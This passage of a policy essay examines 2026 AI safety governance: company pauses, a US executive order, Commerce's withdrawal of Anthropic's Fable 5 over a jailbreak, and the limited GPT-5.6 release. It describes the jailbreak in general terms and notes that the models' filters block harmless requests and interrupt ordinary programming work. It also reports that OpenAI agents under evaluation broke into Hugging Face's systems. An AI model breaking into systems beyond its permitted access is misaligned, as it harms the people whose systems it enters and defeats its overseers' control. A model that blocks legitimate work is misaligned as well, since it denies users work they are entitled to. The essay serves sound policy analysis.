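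OpenAI's written rules held up less well. In May 2026 it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it handled the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it considered the original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. So OpenAI was rewriting its rule for Critical models when it could not rule out having one. It also continued smaller-scale training during the pause, although the framework required it to halt further development if a model did reach that level. The change followed evidence about the hazard the rule covered, which suggests OpenAI was learning, but the new rules will be better evidence of that than the timing.

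Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. He wrote that smaller-scale research would continue and that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, even while its policy still contained the promise to do so. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after removing that promise.

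This is good evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule, but weaker evidence that the rule was unnecessary, because Amodei chose a delay whose length and timing suited Anthropic. The old promise would have mattered most when a pause was expensive and he did not want one.

### How much a delay costs

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The effect is probably this small partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

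The estimate suggests that the delay does less to slow AI down than it might appear, but it also weakens the argument that a careful company would fall too far behind if it stopped. If six weeks of extra work on security and alignment sets progress back by only a few days, Anthropic loses little, and the main question is whether it uses the time well. Earlier in the year, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each slowed down without that help, though only briefly.

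The race model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Safety does take resources. OpenAI's new monitoring will use roughly 20 percent of the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. But carelessness also causes delays, as when the Hugging Face incident held up OpenAI's training. A reader of the race paper had objected in an online discussion, *AI arms race*, that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader could maintain a safety level of 2*d*/*e* instead of *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 percent to 40 percent, the same improvement as halving the hostility.

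The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. So far, companies have released one AI model after another, and a firm that releases a month late loses customers but not the whole market. The assumption would become more realistic if AI could largely automate AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply at roughly that point, when they would be hardest to keep.

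Finally, nobody in the model pays extra for safety. A military customer might, since soldiers suffer when their equipment fails. If that customer rejected unreliable AI models, testing would help developers win contracts. The Navy's commanders did reject unreliable targeting pods, but the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models rewards speed.

Even a more demanding Pentagon would pay for protection against only some of the dangers that Anthropic's pause was meant to address. An officer will eventually notice if a model gives bad answers about logistics, but has no reason to notice whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon or whether thieves could copy it from the developer's servers. Those dangers fall mostly on people who are not customers, so a government that wants protection from them has to seek it as a regulator rather than as a buyer.

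## When the US government held back AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept new models from Anthropic and OpenAI away from most customers for two to three weeks. The United States has no formal licensing system for AI, but Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it now has one in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he pointed out that the public still could not read the rules or learn which models they cover.

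The government's concern grew after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
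2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Trump also wrote that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. He had withdrawn an earlier version because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

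NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised the benchmark as something a workable mandatory system would also need. There is a case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score poorly and avoid designation, but secrecy about the rules is harder to justify. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release information about it.

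### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so only its safeguards kept the public from using the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

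Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, but he did not explain why he thought so (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026). Anthropic soon worked out that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud business, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

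The administration and Anthropic disagree about how seriously the company took the warning. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond properly to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

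### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Commerce had often sent similar private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but none had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

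The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model itself. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

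Commerce could answer that access gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign company with enough access can train its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

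A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick had therefore taken two models off the market worldwide with fewer checks than an ordinary export licence application receives.

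### What changed in nineteen days

Anthropic described the tests and repairs in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, including several weaker ones of its own, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

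This is good evidence that Amazon's finding was minor, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have revealed. Anthropic argued that the breach stayed within a safety margin, because it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic had this margin in place before it released the model, whereas NASA worked out its margin for the shuttle's O-rings after finding damage.

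Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. An attacker could still try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic said the few answers still getting through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors users for repeated misuse. The new filter interrupts ordinary programming work more often than before.

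The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, did the testing for the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why Anthropic had to withdraw the whole model while it improved one filter.

Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

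Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. This may be the most useful result, because evaluators can look for jailbreaks before a model is released. The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and the promise expanded that work.

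With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would have four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, although the prompting seems to have needed little skill. A scale like this would make it harder for officials to recall a model over something weaker models can also do, and for a developer to dismiss something weaker models can't do. But the companies drafting the scale would be subject to its results, so the government would need to check their scores.

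### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies. It had not expected such strict limits (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

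Delaying the wider release of GPT-5.6 would reportedly let American intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it also kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best way to get permission for a wider release.

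CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours of computing time on an automated search for broad jailbreaks and had hired outside testers. Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot judge how much the extra days added to this earlier work.

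### How voluntary the system is

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. A week after the GPT-5.6 launch, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. The official was right about the wording of the order, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request because the government had just forced Anthropic's two best models off the market.

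Conner had made this argument at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion as early as June 26. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warned that secret rules would let a president approve one company's model and block a rival's for political reasons.

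Some observers suspected this had already happened, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk only three months earlier. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against that suspicion, since OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. Still, the government made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order with penalties attached. It may have done so out of hostility, or only because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials became worried.

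### The government as tester and customer

Before 2026, outsiders could test some frontier models but could not stop a release. In June 2026, government testers gained influence over when a model reached the public, and both companies changed their products before officials relented. The burden of proof also moved to the developers, as the Drell panel had wanted for nuclear weapons.

But Anthropic did not know what it had to prove. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what tests he had relied on, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to restore access, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). CAISI is independent of the developers, but it is part of Lutnick's department and he signed the order, so disagreeing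 with him would put it in a difficult position.

Secrecy could reduce outside testing. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and losing testers like it would offset some of the benefit of working more closely with CAISI.

The government also wants to use the models itself. In the same order, Trump called for deploying the best and most secure technology "rapidly" and told officials to help federal agencies get covered models where appropriate. The NSA decides what counts as a covered model, and it is part of the Pentagon, which wants new models within 30 days of public release. The NSA also spies on foreign computers, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is valuable to it.

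Slowing a public release can therefore serve a military customer as well as public safety. If the NSA has a model weeks before anyone else, it can look for dangers, but it can also use the model while its adversaries have nothing as good. Early access could also give the Pentagon's testers a head start on the 30-day deadline. No public evidence shows that the government's interest as a customer affected either decision in June. The risk is that officials will concentrate on whether an enemy could misuse a model and pay less attention to whether it is reliable enough for their own use.

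The framework also leaves out some important dangers. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, and its early access comes shortly before release. OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented the attack.

### The cost in the race with China

RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that holding models back could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Government testing gives some idea of the size of that risk. On June 16, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable model that anyone could download at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model from February.

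The American lead was therefore at least four to six months, while the delays in June lasted thirteen and nineteen days. Even if every release were delayed by 30 days, the delays would not add up from one model to the next, provided developers kept working in the meantime. Delays would do more harm if they slowed research or drove customers to foreign suppliers. A delay that applied to every leading developer would also ease the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, since a careful company would no longer have to wait alone. Meta and SpaceX's AI business released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but the public does not know whether officials reviewed those models too.

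CAISI published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2's abilities and safeguards on July 8, the day before GPT-5.6 became generally available. CAISI does not appear to have published a similar report on GPT-5.6 or Fable 5.
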